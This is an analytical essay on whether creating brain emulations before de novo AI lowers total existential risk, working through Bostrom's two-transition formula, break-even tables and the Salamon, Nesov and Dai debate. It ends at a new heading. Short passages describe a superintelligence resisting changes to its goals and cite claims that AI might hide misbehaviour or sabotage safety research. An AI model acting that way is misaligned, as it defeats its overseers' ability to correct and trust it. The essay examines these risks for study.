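# The combined risk of two AI transitions when brain emulation comes first

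## Two routes to superintelligence and the risks on each

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a human mind as software. An emulation would copy the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In nearly all work on machine intelligence, engineers instead design a system, or train one on data, without copying anybody's brain. Some writers call the result de novo AI.

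Either route could eventually lead to machines far more capable than any human, and either could go badly wrong. Several writers on AI risk have argued that the world would be safer if emulations came first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the concern that de novo AI would probably still follow, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions when it might otherwise have faced one. Emulation first is therefore safer only if the combined risk of both transitions is lower than the risk of going straight to de novo AI.

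### How whole brain emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a technical roadmap for emulating brains. They took the term "emulation" from computing and distinguished it from "simulation". Suppose a rule f determines a system's next state from its present state and inputs. A second system simulates the first if, given the same starting state and inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so an emulation could not be expected to match its original thought for thought. Sandberg and Bostrom required only that it stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

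In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided brain emulation into three stages, beginning with scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain after death, perhaps by vitrification, which turns the tissue into a kind of glass. A machine would then cut the brain into thin slices, and an array of electron microscopes would scan them in parallel. Stains would bring out different structural and chemical features.

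In the second stage, translation, software would turn the stack of images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, then combine the map with computational models of how each type of neuron or synapse behaves. A wiring diagram alone would not be enough. Biologists have known the complete wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, since the mid-1980s. Bostrom noted that to emulate the worm, they would also need to know which synapses excite and which inhibit, how strong the connections are, and various facts about how the cells behave over time. In 2014 nobody had all of this information.

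Finally, a powerful enough computer runs the resulting structure. If everything worked, the software would have the original person's memory and personality, and it could live in a virtual world or act in the physical one through a robot.

On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, engineers need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules that carry it from one moment to the next, but not a theory of how thought works. They thought it entirely possible to know every component and still not see how the components produce intelligence or consciousness. With poorer scanners and slower computers, though, engineers would have to understand more about the brain to know what they could leave out. Bostrom's best guess was that a workable model would include individual neurons, their connections, some of their branching structure and maybe a few variables for each synapse. But according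 to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online group that read Bostrom's book, the physicist Richard Jones has argued that only a simulation at the level of molecules would work, and that the project is therefore infeasible.

Bostrom distinguished three grades of successful emulation. A high-fidelity emulation has all the knowledge, skills and values of the original. A distorted one can do most of the same intellectual work but has some significantly non-human dispositions. A generic one is something like an infant, without the adult's memories but able to learn most of what a person can learn. He thought the first emulation would quite likely be of one of the lower grades. This weakens the argument that emulations should come first because they would have human values, since only a high-fidelity emulation would have all of the original's values.

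### De novo AI and neuromorphic AI

A de novo system need not resemble a human mind. Bostrom expected most AIs to be extremely alien, both in how they think and in what they are good at, and he saw no reason to expect them to have human motives. Love, hate and pride are complex products of evolution, and engineers would have to make a deliberate, substantial effort to recreate them. He saw this as both a problem and an opportunity, presumably because a designer need not reproduce human vices either.

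Neuromorphic AI lies between the two routes, borrowing parts of the brain's organisation without reproducing a person's mind or motives. In 2017, Daniel Eth, an applied physicist at Yale, distinguished the three: de novo AI, built from the ground up; neuromorphic AI, based loosely on the principles of the human brain; and emulation of one particular brain.

The borders between neuromorphic AI, other AI and brain emulation are fuzzy. Artificial neural networks were originally inspired by neuroanatomy, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has roots in behaviourist psychology, but neither technique makes a system brain-like in any strong sense. To distinguish emulations from neuromorphic AI, Bostrom suggested counting a system as an emulation if it reproduces either the values of a particular or generic human being, or the whole range of a human being's ways of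 thinking and evaluating, because this would plausibly affect whether people can control it. On this test, a machine could contain a great deal of copied cortex and still be neuromorphic AI, with motives nobody chose or recognises.

Experts have disagreed sharply about whether emulation matters to the arrival of human-level machines. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most, and let each respondent pick more than one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI.

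### Superintelligence and existential catastrophe

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Even the strongest chess program does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious.

At ordinary speed, an emulation would be about as capable as the person it came from, and so not a superintelligence. But a computer can run a program faster and run many copies of it, so emulations might become much faster and more numerous than biological humans while each one still thought recognisably like a human. De novo AI could go further, to minds better in quality than any human's, and it is supposed to arrive eventually whichever technology comes first.

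The control problem is how to get a superintelligence to do what its makers want. Bostrom thought it looked difficult and that humanity would probably have only one attempt. A superintelligence with hostile or merely indifferent goals would have reason to stop people from replacing it or changing those goals, and it would be more capable than they were. Its makers might therefore be unable to learn from a failure and try again, as engineers usually can.

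The risk on both routes is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. The second part of this definition matters when comparing the routes, because a permanent tyranny could qualify even if it killed nobody, and either emulated soldiers and police or a de novo AI could conceivably sustain one. A transition here is the period in which a new form of machine intelligence arrives and may cause an existential catastrophe.

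### Step risk and state risk

Dangers on this scale come in two kinds, which depend on time in very different ways. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Examples include asteroid strikes and nuclear war in a world of rival armed states. Suppose, for illustration, that such dangers add up to a steady 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. The cumulative chance would be about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a century.

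A step risk comes from the transition between one condition and another, and it ends when the transition does. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. The risk depends on how well people have prepared. He thought the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff (the climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence) is fast. It might then make little difference whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. A slow transition would blur the distinction between step and state risks, because a world that spent decades partway through it would also be in a dangerous state.

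The distinction seems to originate with Bostrom's book, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, although some mentions of it are older. Step risks are also called transition risks.

Both kinds of risk bear on which machine minds should come first. Each transition carries its own step risk. If the emulation-first order also takes longer, the world spends the extra years exposed to state risks that a well-controlled superintelligence might have removed. In 2014, Bostrom judged these state risks low enough that a decade's delay would add only a very minor existential risk, while the extra time to prepare might significantly reduce later step risks.

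### One arrow or two

Bostrom compared the two orders in a small diagram, where each arrow represents a transition that could end in existential catastrophe. If AI comes first, there is one arrow, to AI. If emulation comes first, there are two, one to emulation and another from emulation to AI. He described the total risk of the second path as the sum of the two risks, with the later one counting only if humanity has survived the earlier one, and gave the exact formula in an endnote. In his caption, he allowed that the transition to AI might be less risky in a world that already has emulations. The case for emulation first depends on that possibility.

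There is reason to expect de novo AI to follow brain emulation. Emulations would not make it any less feasible, and Bostrom held that mature AI would be the more powerful technology. Human minds, emulated or not, pass on knowledge slowly through language, whereas copies of an AI could transfer skills and information directly. A designed mind could also leave out the parts of the brain that evolved for problems software does not have, take full advantage of fast processors, and add new modules for particular tasks. It might also have commercial advantages, since it could be easier to patent and would not raise the same moral problems as putting copied people to work.

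Mature AI would make emulation obsolete, except as a way of preserving individual people, but a world of emulations would still have a strong incentive to build AI that improves on emulation, and might do so quickly. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that if human researchers can design such a system, simulated humans can design it faster. Salamon also mentioned the alternative that research somehow stops for good, in which case the system is never built.

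If AI comes first, there is no comparable risk from a second transition. People or machines might well build emulations later, but the more powerful technology would already be in place, and whether the future went well would already depend mostly on that.

Bostrom had earlier applied the same reasoning to molecular nanotechnology. Superintelligence would reduce the risks of nanotechnology but not vice versa, so developing superintelligence first could mean facing only its own risks instead of both sets. Even in that case he did not treat the argument as decisive, because facing an easier challenge first might push humanity to build better institutions and think harder about the next one.

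### The debate up to 2014

The question of order predates the diagram. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, held a workshop on whether emulation was feasible. The participants discussed only the science and left ethics and social consequences for other meetings. Sandberg and Bostrom published the resulting roadmap in 2008. No comprehensive evaluation of the field had followed by the time of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023).

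In an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in every area. Salamon reported this result in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011).

That abstract dates from June 2011. The same month, Sandberg and Richard Loosemore disagreed about which route was safer in a mailing-list thread titled *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a short report on a two-day workshop held after that year's Singularity Summit. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a 2012 online discussion of the workshop report, one participant wrote that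 much of the two institutes' strategy work over the previous five years was going into a forthcoming monograph by Bostrom. The monograph came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, with the two-arrow diagram on page 243.

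## The arithmetic of one transition against two

Bostrom described the total risk of the emulation-first path as a sum, but endnote 24 to chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* gives the exact form. If p1 and p2 are the probabilities of failure at the two steps, the total probability of failure is

p1 + (1 − p1)p2

because, in Bostrom's words, "one can fail terminally only once". The factor (1 − p1) is the chance that humanity is still there to face the second transition. Someone who simply adds p1 to p2 applies the second risk at full strength even to futures that have already ended, and so overstates the total by p1 × p2.

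*Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities*, a blog post on adding probabilities, uses a coin as its example. Each flip has a 50% chance of tails, so adding the chances for two flips gives 100%, yet both flips can land heads. For two independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 2p − p². If p is tiny, p² hardly matters. People who add up micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) can ignore it because the uncertainty in their estimates is much larger than p².

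Adding two risks gives a good estimate of their combined risk only when both are small, and the risks that people assign to superintelligence are often not tiny. Two risks of 5% add up to 10%, which is close enough to the exact total of 9.75% for most purposes. But two risks of 50% add up to 100%, when the exact total is 75%, and two risks of 60% add up to an impossible 120%, when the exact total is 84%.

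Bostrom's formula holds even if the two failures are not independent, because p2 is the risk at the second transition among futures that survived the first. Links between the two dangers can change the value of p2, but not the formula.

### The quantities to compare

It helps to give each probability a name and a letter:

- The AI-first risk, a, is the probability that the transition to de novo superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe if no emulations exist beforehand.
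- The emulation-step risk, e, is the probability that the transition to emulation ends in existential catastrophe.
- The second-step risk, s, is the probability that the later transition to de novo superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe, given that humanity survived the emulation step.
- The total emulation-first risk, T, is the probability of failing at either step.

In these letters, Bostrom's formula is

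T = e + (1 − e)s

and the question is whether T is smaller than a.

Humanity survives both transitions with probability (1 − e)(1 − s), and the single transition with probability 1 − a. Salamon framed the issue similarly, as whether passing through emulation makes a good final state more or less likely.

The risk s covers everything that might happen after the emulation step, including a permanent halt to AI research. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a halt, which would not itself be a catastrophe, and the transition would otherwise carry a 20% risk. Then s is 18%.

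The AI-first risk, a, leaves out any danger from emulations that arrive after superintelligence. Bostrom's diagram sets that danger at zero. If it were 1%, an AI-first risk of 20% would rise to a total of 20.8%, which would slightly help the case for emulation first. Neither a nor T, the total risk when emulation comes first, includes catastrophes from unrelated causes during any extra years that the emulation-first order takes.

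### The break-even point

Emulation first is the safer order if T is below a:

e + (1 − e)s < a

Subtracting e from both sides leaves

(1 − e)s < a − e

and dividing by (1 − e), which is positive unless the emulation step is certain to fail, gives

s < (a − e)/(1 − e)

The right-hand side is the break-even value of s, the second-step risk below which emulation first is safer than AI first.

Suppose that a is 20%, the figure Bostrom picked arbitrarily in another endnote to illustrate a point about timing, and that e is 5%. The break-even value of s is then 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%. So emulations would have to reduce the risk of the AI transition from 20% to below 15.8% to make up for the danger of creating them.

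Now suppose emulations would halve the risk of the AI transition, so s is 10%. Of a thousand futures that take the emulation-first path, 50 fail at the emulation step, and 95 of the remaining 950 fail at the AI step. That makes 145 failures, so T is 14.5%. Of a thousand futures that go straight to de novo AI, 200 fail. Emulation first is safer by 5.5 percentage points.

This result depends on the emulation step being fairly safe. Keep a at 20% and s at 10%, and let e rise. At e = 8%, T is 17.2%, and emulation first still has the lower total. The two orders are equally risky when

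e + (1 − e) × 0.10 = 0.20

which simplifies to 0.9e = 0.10, so e is 11.1%. Above that, AI first is safer, although emulations would still halve the risk of the AI transition for anyone who lived to see it. In this example, then, it is not enough for the emulation step to be somewhat safer than going straight to AI. It has to be a little more than half as risky at most.

The general limit on e is (a − s)/(1 − s). This is the break-even formula with e and s swapped, because the chance of surviving both steps is a product and the order of the factors doesn't matter. A person can therefore estimate whichever risk seems easier and calculate the limit on the other.

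### Comparisons that do not settle the order

It is tempting to think that two dangerous transitions must be worse than one. That would be true if the second transition were just as dangerous as the single one. Setting s equal to a gives

T = a + e(1 − a)

which is higher than a whenever e is above zero and a is below 100%. With a at 20% and e at 5%, the total would be 24%, and the emulation step would have added four percentage points of risk for nothing. But s may be well below a, because emulations would already exist by the second transition. Two risks of 5% and 10% are together smaller than one risk of 20%.

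The opposite error is to compare only the first transition in each order. Emulation first can be safer only if e is below a, because T can never be less than e. If e were 25% and a were 20%, emulation first would be riskier even if the later AI transition were perfectly safe. But an e below a is not sufficient, because the AI transition is still to come. With a at 20%, e at 5% and s at 18%, T is 22.1%, so emulation first is riskier even though its first step carries a quarter of the risk of going straight to AI.

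In this last example s is also below a, so each step of the emulation-first path is safer than the single step on the other path, but the path as a whole is still more dangerous. This is why Bostrom could think that emulations would probably make the AI transition less risky and still find the comparison of totals very unclear. *Superintelligence 27*, a later set of notes for the online group that read his book, summarises him as holding that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition. That is a claim about e, whereas Bostrom's sentence was about s, and even both claims together would not settle which path is riskier.

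It is also not enough for the second transition to be much more dangerous than the first. Eth (2017) replied to Bostrom's argument in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, judging the later shift to de novo AI much riskier than the initial shift to emulation. If so, the main danger or benefit of emulation would lie in how it changed the AI transition.

If e is small, this seems right as a way to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish how much emulations would have to help. In the example above, s is more than three times e, and emulation first still has the higher total risk. The conclusion also depends on Eth's argument that emulations would make the later transition safer. With e at 5% and a at 20%, emulations would have to reduce the later transition's risk by more than a fifth for emulation first to be safer overall.

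### How far the second-step risk has to fall

That fraction is a convenient way to state the break-even condition. The required fall is the percentage by which s must lie below a for the emulation-first order to be no riskier than the AI-first order. To find it, take the gap between a and the break-even value of s, and divide by a:

required fall = [a − (a − e)/(1 − e)] / a

Putting the top line over the common denominator (1 − e) gives a(1 − e) − (a − e), which simplifies to e − ae, or e(1 − a). So

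required fall = e(1 − a) / [a(1 − e)]

The expression is easier to understand as a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4 and a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. Rearranging the formula gives

required fall = [e/(1 − e)] / [a/(1 − a)]

This is the odds of failure at the emulation step divided by the odds of failure in the AI-first case. For e = 5% and a = 20%, it is 1/19 divided by 1/4, which is 4/19, or 21%.

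The table gives the required fall for a range of illustrative values. None of them is anybody's estimate of the actual risks.

| Emulation-step risk (e) | a = 5% | a = 10% | a = 20% | a = 50% | a = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 100% | 47% | 21% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | Impossible | 100% | 44% | 11% | 1.2% |

A required fall of 100% means emulations would have to remove all the risk from the AI transition just to match the AI-first order. "Impossible" means the emulation step alone is more dangerous than going straight to AI.

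The numbers drop quickly from left to right. At e = 5%, someone who puts the AI-first risk at 10% needs emulations to cut it nearly in half, while someone who puts it at 90% needs a cut of only about one part in 170. Odds rise much faster than probabilities near the top of the scale (a 50% risk has odds of 1 to 1, and a 90% risk has odds of 9 to 1), so the required cut is very small for people who expect the AI transition to go badly. This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's view that the emulation-first path should attract mainly people who are pessimistic about AI.

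Two people could therefore agree about everything to do with emulations and still disagree about the order. Suppose they both put e at 5% and think that having emulations would cut the risk of the AI transition by 30%. If one of them puts a at 10%, then s is 7% and T is 11.65%, which is higher than a, so AI should come first. If the other puts a at 20%, then s is 14% and T is 18.3%, which is lower than a, so emulation should come first. More research on emulation would not resolve their disagreement unless it changed their estimates of e or the 30%.

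If both risks are small, their odds are close to their probabilities, so the required fall is roughly e/a. For an emulation-step risk of 1% and an AI-first risk of 10%, this approximation gives a required fall of 10%, while the exact figure is 9.1%. Treating the total risk as e + s gives the same approximation.

For pessimists, however, the shortcut of adding the two risks can reverse the conclusion about which path is safer. If a = 90%, e = 5%, and emulations would cut the risk of the AI transition by 5%, then s = 85.5%. The plain sum is 90.5%, slightly worse than going straight to AI, but the exact total is 86.2%, which is clearly better. The sum is too high because many of the futures that fail at the emulation step would have failed at the AI step anyway. Bostrom's endnote therefore matters most to pessimists, who are the most likely to favour emulation first.

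### The size of the gain

Passing the break-even point says only which order is safer, and the difference could be very small. To measure it, let r be the actual proportional fall in risk, so that s = (1 − r)a. The gain from putting emulation first is a − T. Substituting the formula for T gives

a − e − (1 − e)(1 − r)a

which simplifies to

gain = ra(1 − e) − e(1 − a)

The term ra(1 − e) is the benefit of emulations, which reduce the risk of the AI transition by ra, but only in futures that survive the emulation step. The term e(1 − a) is the risk that the emulation step would add if emulations did nothing to make AI safer. It is smaller than e because some futures that fail at the emulation step would have failed at the AI transition anyway.

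In the case just described, with a at 90%, e at 5% and r at 5%, emulation first removes 4.3 percentage points of risk and adds half a point, a net reduction of 3.8 points. The fall in AI risk is more than eight times what is needed to break even. A person with these views should therefore prefer emulation first, even though the risk of catastrophe is still 86.2%.

Lowering the total risk by 3.8 percentage points removes only about a twenty-fourth of it, but raises the chance of survival from 10% to 13.8%, an increase of more than a third. If the whole future is at stake, even one percentage point is worth a great deal, though a slight error in one of the estimates could easily eliminate a gain of that size.

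The next table shows the gain, in percentage points, for several values of a and r, with e fixed at 5%. The figures are again illustrative, and a negative number means that AI first is safer.

| AI-first risk (a) | Risk falls by 5% | Risk falls by 20% | Risk falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.0 | −2.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | −3.1 | −0.2 | 5.5 |
| 50% | −0.1 | 7.0 | 21.3 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 16.6 | 42.3 |

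In the top row, even if emulations halved the risk of the AI transition, developing them first would lower the total risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the risk added by the emulation step would offset almost all the benefit. In the bottom row, the same halving would lower the total risk by about 42 points, because there is far more AI risk to remove and the emulation step adds very little to the total.

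The gain from putting emulation first is at most a − e, which would require emulations to make the later transition perfectly safe (r = 100%). If the AI-first risk is 10% and the emulation-step risk is 5%, changing the order can lower the total risk by no more than five percentage points.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates the value of emulation research. It assumes that, in worlds where emulations are very valuable for safety, getting them in time would reduce existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points. The author considered this figure reasonable and generous, but very underconstrained. The memo's scenario differs somewhat from Bostrom's, since emulations arrive after the first human-level AI, during a global moratorium on further development. The formula still shows what a gain of that size would require if emulation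 simply came first.

If e is 5%, a net gain of ten points is possible only if a is at least 15%, and at exactly 15% emulations would have to remove all the risk from the second transition. They would have to remove 74% of it if a is 20%, 26% if a is 50%, and 12% if a is 90%. A ten-point gain is therefore very ambitious by the estimates of someone who thinks AI is fairly safe, but modest by a pessimist's.

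The memo also sets aside some possible downsides of emulation, so its ten points may be closer to the benefit term than to the net gain. In that case, subtracting the cost term would reduce the figure by four points if a is 20%, but by only half a point if a is 90%.

The formula for T also shows how much making either step safer reduces the total risk. Lowering e by one percentage point lowers the total by (1 − s) points, and lowering s by one point lowers it by (1 − e) points. In the earlier example, with e at 5% and s at 10%, these reductions are 0.90 and 0.95 points, so the two kinds of safety work are worth about the same, point for point. With e at 5% and s at 85.5%, lowering e by one point reduces the total by only 0.145 points, while lowering s by one point still reduces it by 0.95. Someone who is that worried about AI should care much more about how emulations would affect the second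 transition than about small differences in the danger of creating them, unless lowering e by a point is at least six or seven times easier than lowering s by a point.

The same pessimist could accept a fairly dangerous emulation step. With a at 90% and s at 85.5%, the two orders are equally risky when e is 31%. Someone who puts a at 10% and thinks emulations would halve it could accept an e of at most 5.3%.

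## The case that emulations would make the second transition much safer

With a 5% risk from the emulation transition and a 20% risk from AI if it comes first, emulations would have to reduce the risk of the later AI transition by more than a fifth to offset the risk they add. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman gave several reasons to expect a reduction, and a few of them, if they hold, could make it much larger than that.

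### An unstable state

Salamon described four conditions in which the world could remain permanently: human extinction, totalitarianism, and an intelligence explosion that people either do or do not control. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines.) Neither the present world nor a world of emulations is stable in this sense. Faster AI research would push a world of emulations to keep changing, and so would other pressures. Experimenters could vary an emulated brain, or its education, and copy any improved version across all the available hardware. A clan of copies of one person might take over through business or hacking. If nobody took over, competition might erode human values.

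Salamon thought that passing through emulation would probably improve the odds of a good final state, though she recommended only investigating whether to speed it up. Most of her reasons concern what emulations could do about AI once they existed, so they are reasons to expect a low second-step risk (s). They don't show how dangerous it would be to create emulations.

The informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which favoured emulation, adds little to this. Salamon's abstract gives neither the number of votes nor the wording of the question. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject, so they were unlikely to be representative of experts in general. They might also have meant only that AI would be safer to build in a world with emulations, which is compatible with a higher total risk. The poll shows that the view was popular in one small community, but it doesn't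 indicate how far s would fall.

### A lead multiplied by running speed

Emulations could make the second transition safer by giving researchers more time to think. If several groups are racing to build AI, each has a reason to skimp on safety. A group that gets emulations first, and has enough hardware to run them fast, can give its emulated researchers a very long time to work during even a short lead. It could then finish the safety work before any competitor forced it to hurry.

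Salamon based the length of the lead on the nuclear bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed could do 4,000 years of research in that time. Bostrom imagined a six-month lead with emulations running at 100,000 times human speed, which would give them 50,000 years. He added that the emulations could copy themselves and divide up the problem, so the total amount of work could be even larger.

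The table gives the thinking time for other combinations. Apart from those two results, the figures are illustrations.

| Lead over the next group | 10 times human speed | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | 83 years | 8,300 years |
| Six months | 5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| Four years | 40 years | 4,000 years | 400,000 years |

Both calculations depend on the leading emulations caring about safety. Bostrom stipulated that they would be cooperative, safety-focused and patient. An impatient group with the same lead would have 50,000 years to build a dangerous AI.

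The lead also has to stay undisturbed. A rival might steal the software or attack the project, and a leader who fears that a rival is close may rush. Bostrom conceded in an endnote that the lead might be smaller than in his example. If the leader used its six months to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, it could give its researchers unlimited time. But a singleton might also form before AI without emulations, in which case the chance to create one would no longer be a reason to develop emulations first.

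The weakest assumption seems to be that the problem can be solved by thought alone. Suppose experiments make up 1% of the work, measured at human speed, and emulations can't run them any faster. A hundred years of research would then still take at least a year, so emulations could speed it up at most a hundredfold, however fast they think. Bostrom's six months would produce about 50 years of ordinary progress instead of 50,000, and Salamon's four years would produce about 364. If experiments make up 10% of the work, the figures drop to 5 and 40 years.

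Salamon's seemingly more modest example holds up much better once experiments matter. Beyond a certain speed, a longer lead helps far more than faster emulations.

Research with current AI gives a rough idea of how much safety work might depend on experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents at a time proposed methods, tested them and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's safety scores and perfect scores.

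The agents also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The humans had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from trial and error. Each attempt involved about half an hour of training on one processor, which would feel like almost six years to an emulation running 100,000 times faster than a human.

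That is only an analogy, and the control problem might be much more theoretical. But the analogy makes 50,000 years of uninterrupted progress look very optimistic.

### Nesov's objection and Dai's reply

Even if fast thinking helps, people building dangerous AI can use it too. Vladimir Nesov raised this objection in 2012 on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI risk, in the thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Wei Dai, another member, had stopped most of his work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he thought it helped unsafe AI as much as safe AI. He preferred to leave such work until emulation or another way of enhancing human intelligence arrived.

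Nesov saw friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for humanity, as in a race against unsafe AI and other disasters. He thought that in any given period, someone is more likely to complete an unsafe AI than a friendly one. Emulations would give both kinds of project more time, so he did not expect them to improve the chance that friendly AI comes first.

He did accept that a safety group that dominated emulation could have thousands of subjective years to work on the problem. Without emulations, he thought humanity would have at most 150 years, and more likely 50 to 80. But he thought a safety group was unlikely to dominate emulation, and he saw no reason to think this more likely than solving the problem before emulation.

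Bostrom later illustrated the general point with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. Events would happen sooner, but their outcomes would be the same.

In a toy model, one project is working towards safe AI and another towards unsafe AI. Each has a constant chance of finishing in any short period, and whichever finishes first decides the future. If the unsafe project progresses four times as fast, it wins 80% of the time, even if emulations make both projects a thousand times faster. In this model, emulations reduce the risk only if they speed up the safe project more than the unsafe one.

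Let m be the factor by which emulations speed up safety research, divided by the factor by which they speed up dangerous AI research. In this model, emulations divide the odds of catastrophe by m. The next table gives the m needed for three reductions in risk.

| Fall in the risk of the AI transition | AI-first risk 20% | AI-first risk 50% | AI-first risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.53 |
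| 20% | 1.31 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

Pessimists need a smaller percentage fall in risk to justify emulation first, but in this model any given percentage fall is harder for them to achieve. The first effect is stronger, so the break-even value of m, which is a/(a − e), is lower for pessimists. With an emulation-step risk (e) of 5%, it is 1.33 for someone who puts the AI-first risk (a) at 20% and 1.06 for someone who puts it at 90%.

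Dai replied that the important race would be the one to build emulations. Before emulation, safety researchers have to finish a much harder task than their competitors, so they need far more people and computing power to win the race to AI. A race to build emulations is "fairer", because everyone is trying to build the same thing, and a small margin might be enough to win. Dai also thought that whoever came to dominate emulation, even a group with no prior interest in safety, would have no strong reason to rush into AI, because they would already have most of what it could give them. They could take their time and perhaps decide to build it safely.

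Some invented numbers illustrate the strength of this reply. Suppose safety-minded groups have 30% of the world's research effort, and safe AI takes ten times as much effort as unsafe AI. In a direct race, their rate of progress is 0.03 against 0.70, so they win about 4% of the time. In a race for emulation, they win 30% of the time. If winning lets them shut out everyone else and finish safe AI, and losing leaves their odds in the direct race unchanged, the risk falls by 30%, from 96% to 67%, even though emulations help both kinds of research equally.

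Nesov still thought it improbable that safety researchers would gather more resources than all other AI efforts combined, and he pointed out that much would already be lost by the time the race for emulation began. He suggested that a dominant group might hurry out of "natural stupidity". He saw this as a reason to develop enough theory beforehand to make deliberately delaying AI seem respectable.

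Dai seems right that a fairer race could help a lot, but his reply depends on the winner excluding everyone else. If several groups got emulations at about the same time, the direct race would resume at a higher speed, and Nesov's objection would apply in full.

### Whether fast minds favour safety research

There is still a case that m would be above one even without a dominant group. Emulations would run on the same kind of hardware as the AI programs they were studying. If faster chips sped up both, computers would seem no faster to an emulated programmer.

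Salamon explained the benefit with Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science," that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Improving computers let people do more damage with the same ability. The law would no longer hold for emulations that speed up along with their computers.

A related argument in Salamon's abstract is that emulated researchers running at high speed would have much more thinking time for each unit of computing power. They would therefore have more reason to work out a theory of the AI they were building, and less reason to keep adding hardware until something worked. An AI whose makers understand its design should be easier to control.

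Bostrom made a similar argument about human intelligence that also applies to emulations with exceptional ability. He thought trial and error would play a large part in creating AI but a limited one in solving the control problem, which requires foresight and theoretical insight. Greater intelligence should therefore help more with control than with creating AI. He also expected more intelligent people to be more likely to see why the control problem matters.

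In the earlier calculation about experiments, only the share of research that needs slow experiments limits progress at very high running speeds. If that share is 10% for building AI and 5% for making it safe, m is about 2, and an AI-first risk of 20% would drop to about 11%. If the shares are swapped, m is a half, and the same risk would rise to 33%. These shares are invented, and nobody knows which of the real ones is larger.

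Writers on automated AI research have recently considered almost the same question, with AI systems in place of emulations, and several expect safety to benefit less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) attributes this to safety being harder to measure, partly because an AI may hide its misbehaviour.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) developed this point in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can repeatedly train it, test it and adjust the training. Safety researchers want to know whether a very powerful system will do something terrible when people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by trying. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. If fast emulations faced the same difficulty, they might work for thousands of subjective years and become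 confident in a wrong conclusion.

The online forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI could speed up the area more easily. Capability research averaged 6.45 overall and safety research 5.21. Safety research scored lower on the quality of feedback (3.4 against 7.5) but much higher on not being held back by a shortage of computing power (8.1 against 4.5), the factor that Salamon's argument relies on.

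Some of the other factors would matter less for emulations. Present AI is worse at long tasks and original ideas than at routine engineering, and it might sabotage safety work, while emulated researchers would at least start with human abilities and motives. If we count only feedback and computing power and keep the author's weights, capability research scores 6.0 and safety research 5.8. This recalculation is illustrative, and the author called even the original model highly uncertain. Still, it suggests that much of safety research's disadvantage might disappear if the fast researchers were copied humans, though it doesn't suggest a large advantage.

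Slow experiments may hold back capability research too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model's performance. A value of m somewhat above one is therefore plausible, but these sources give little support for the 2.25 or more needed to halve the risk.

### Many copies of one researcher

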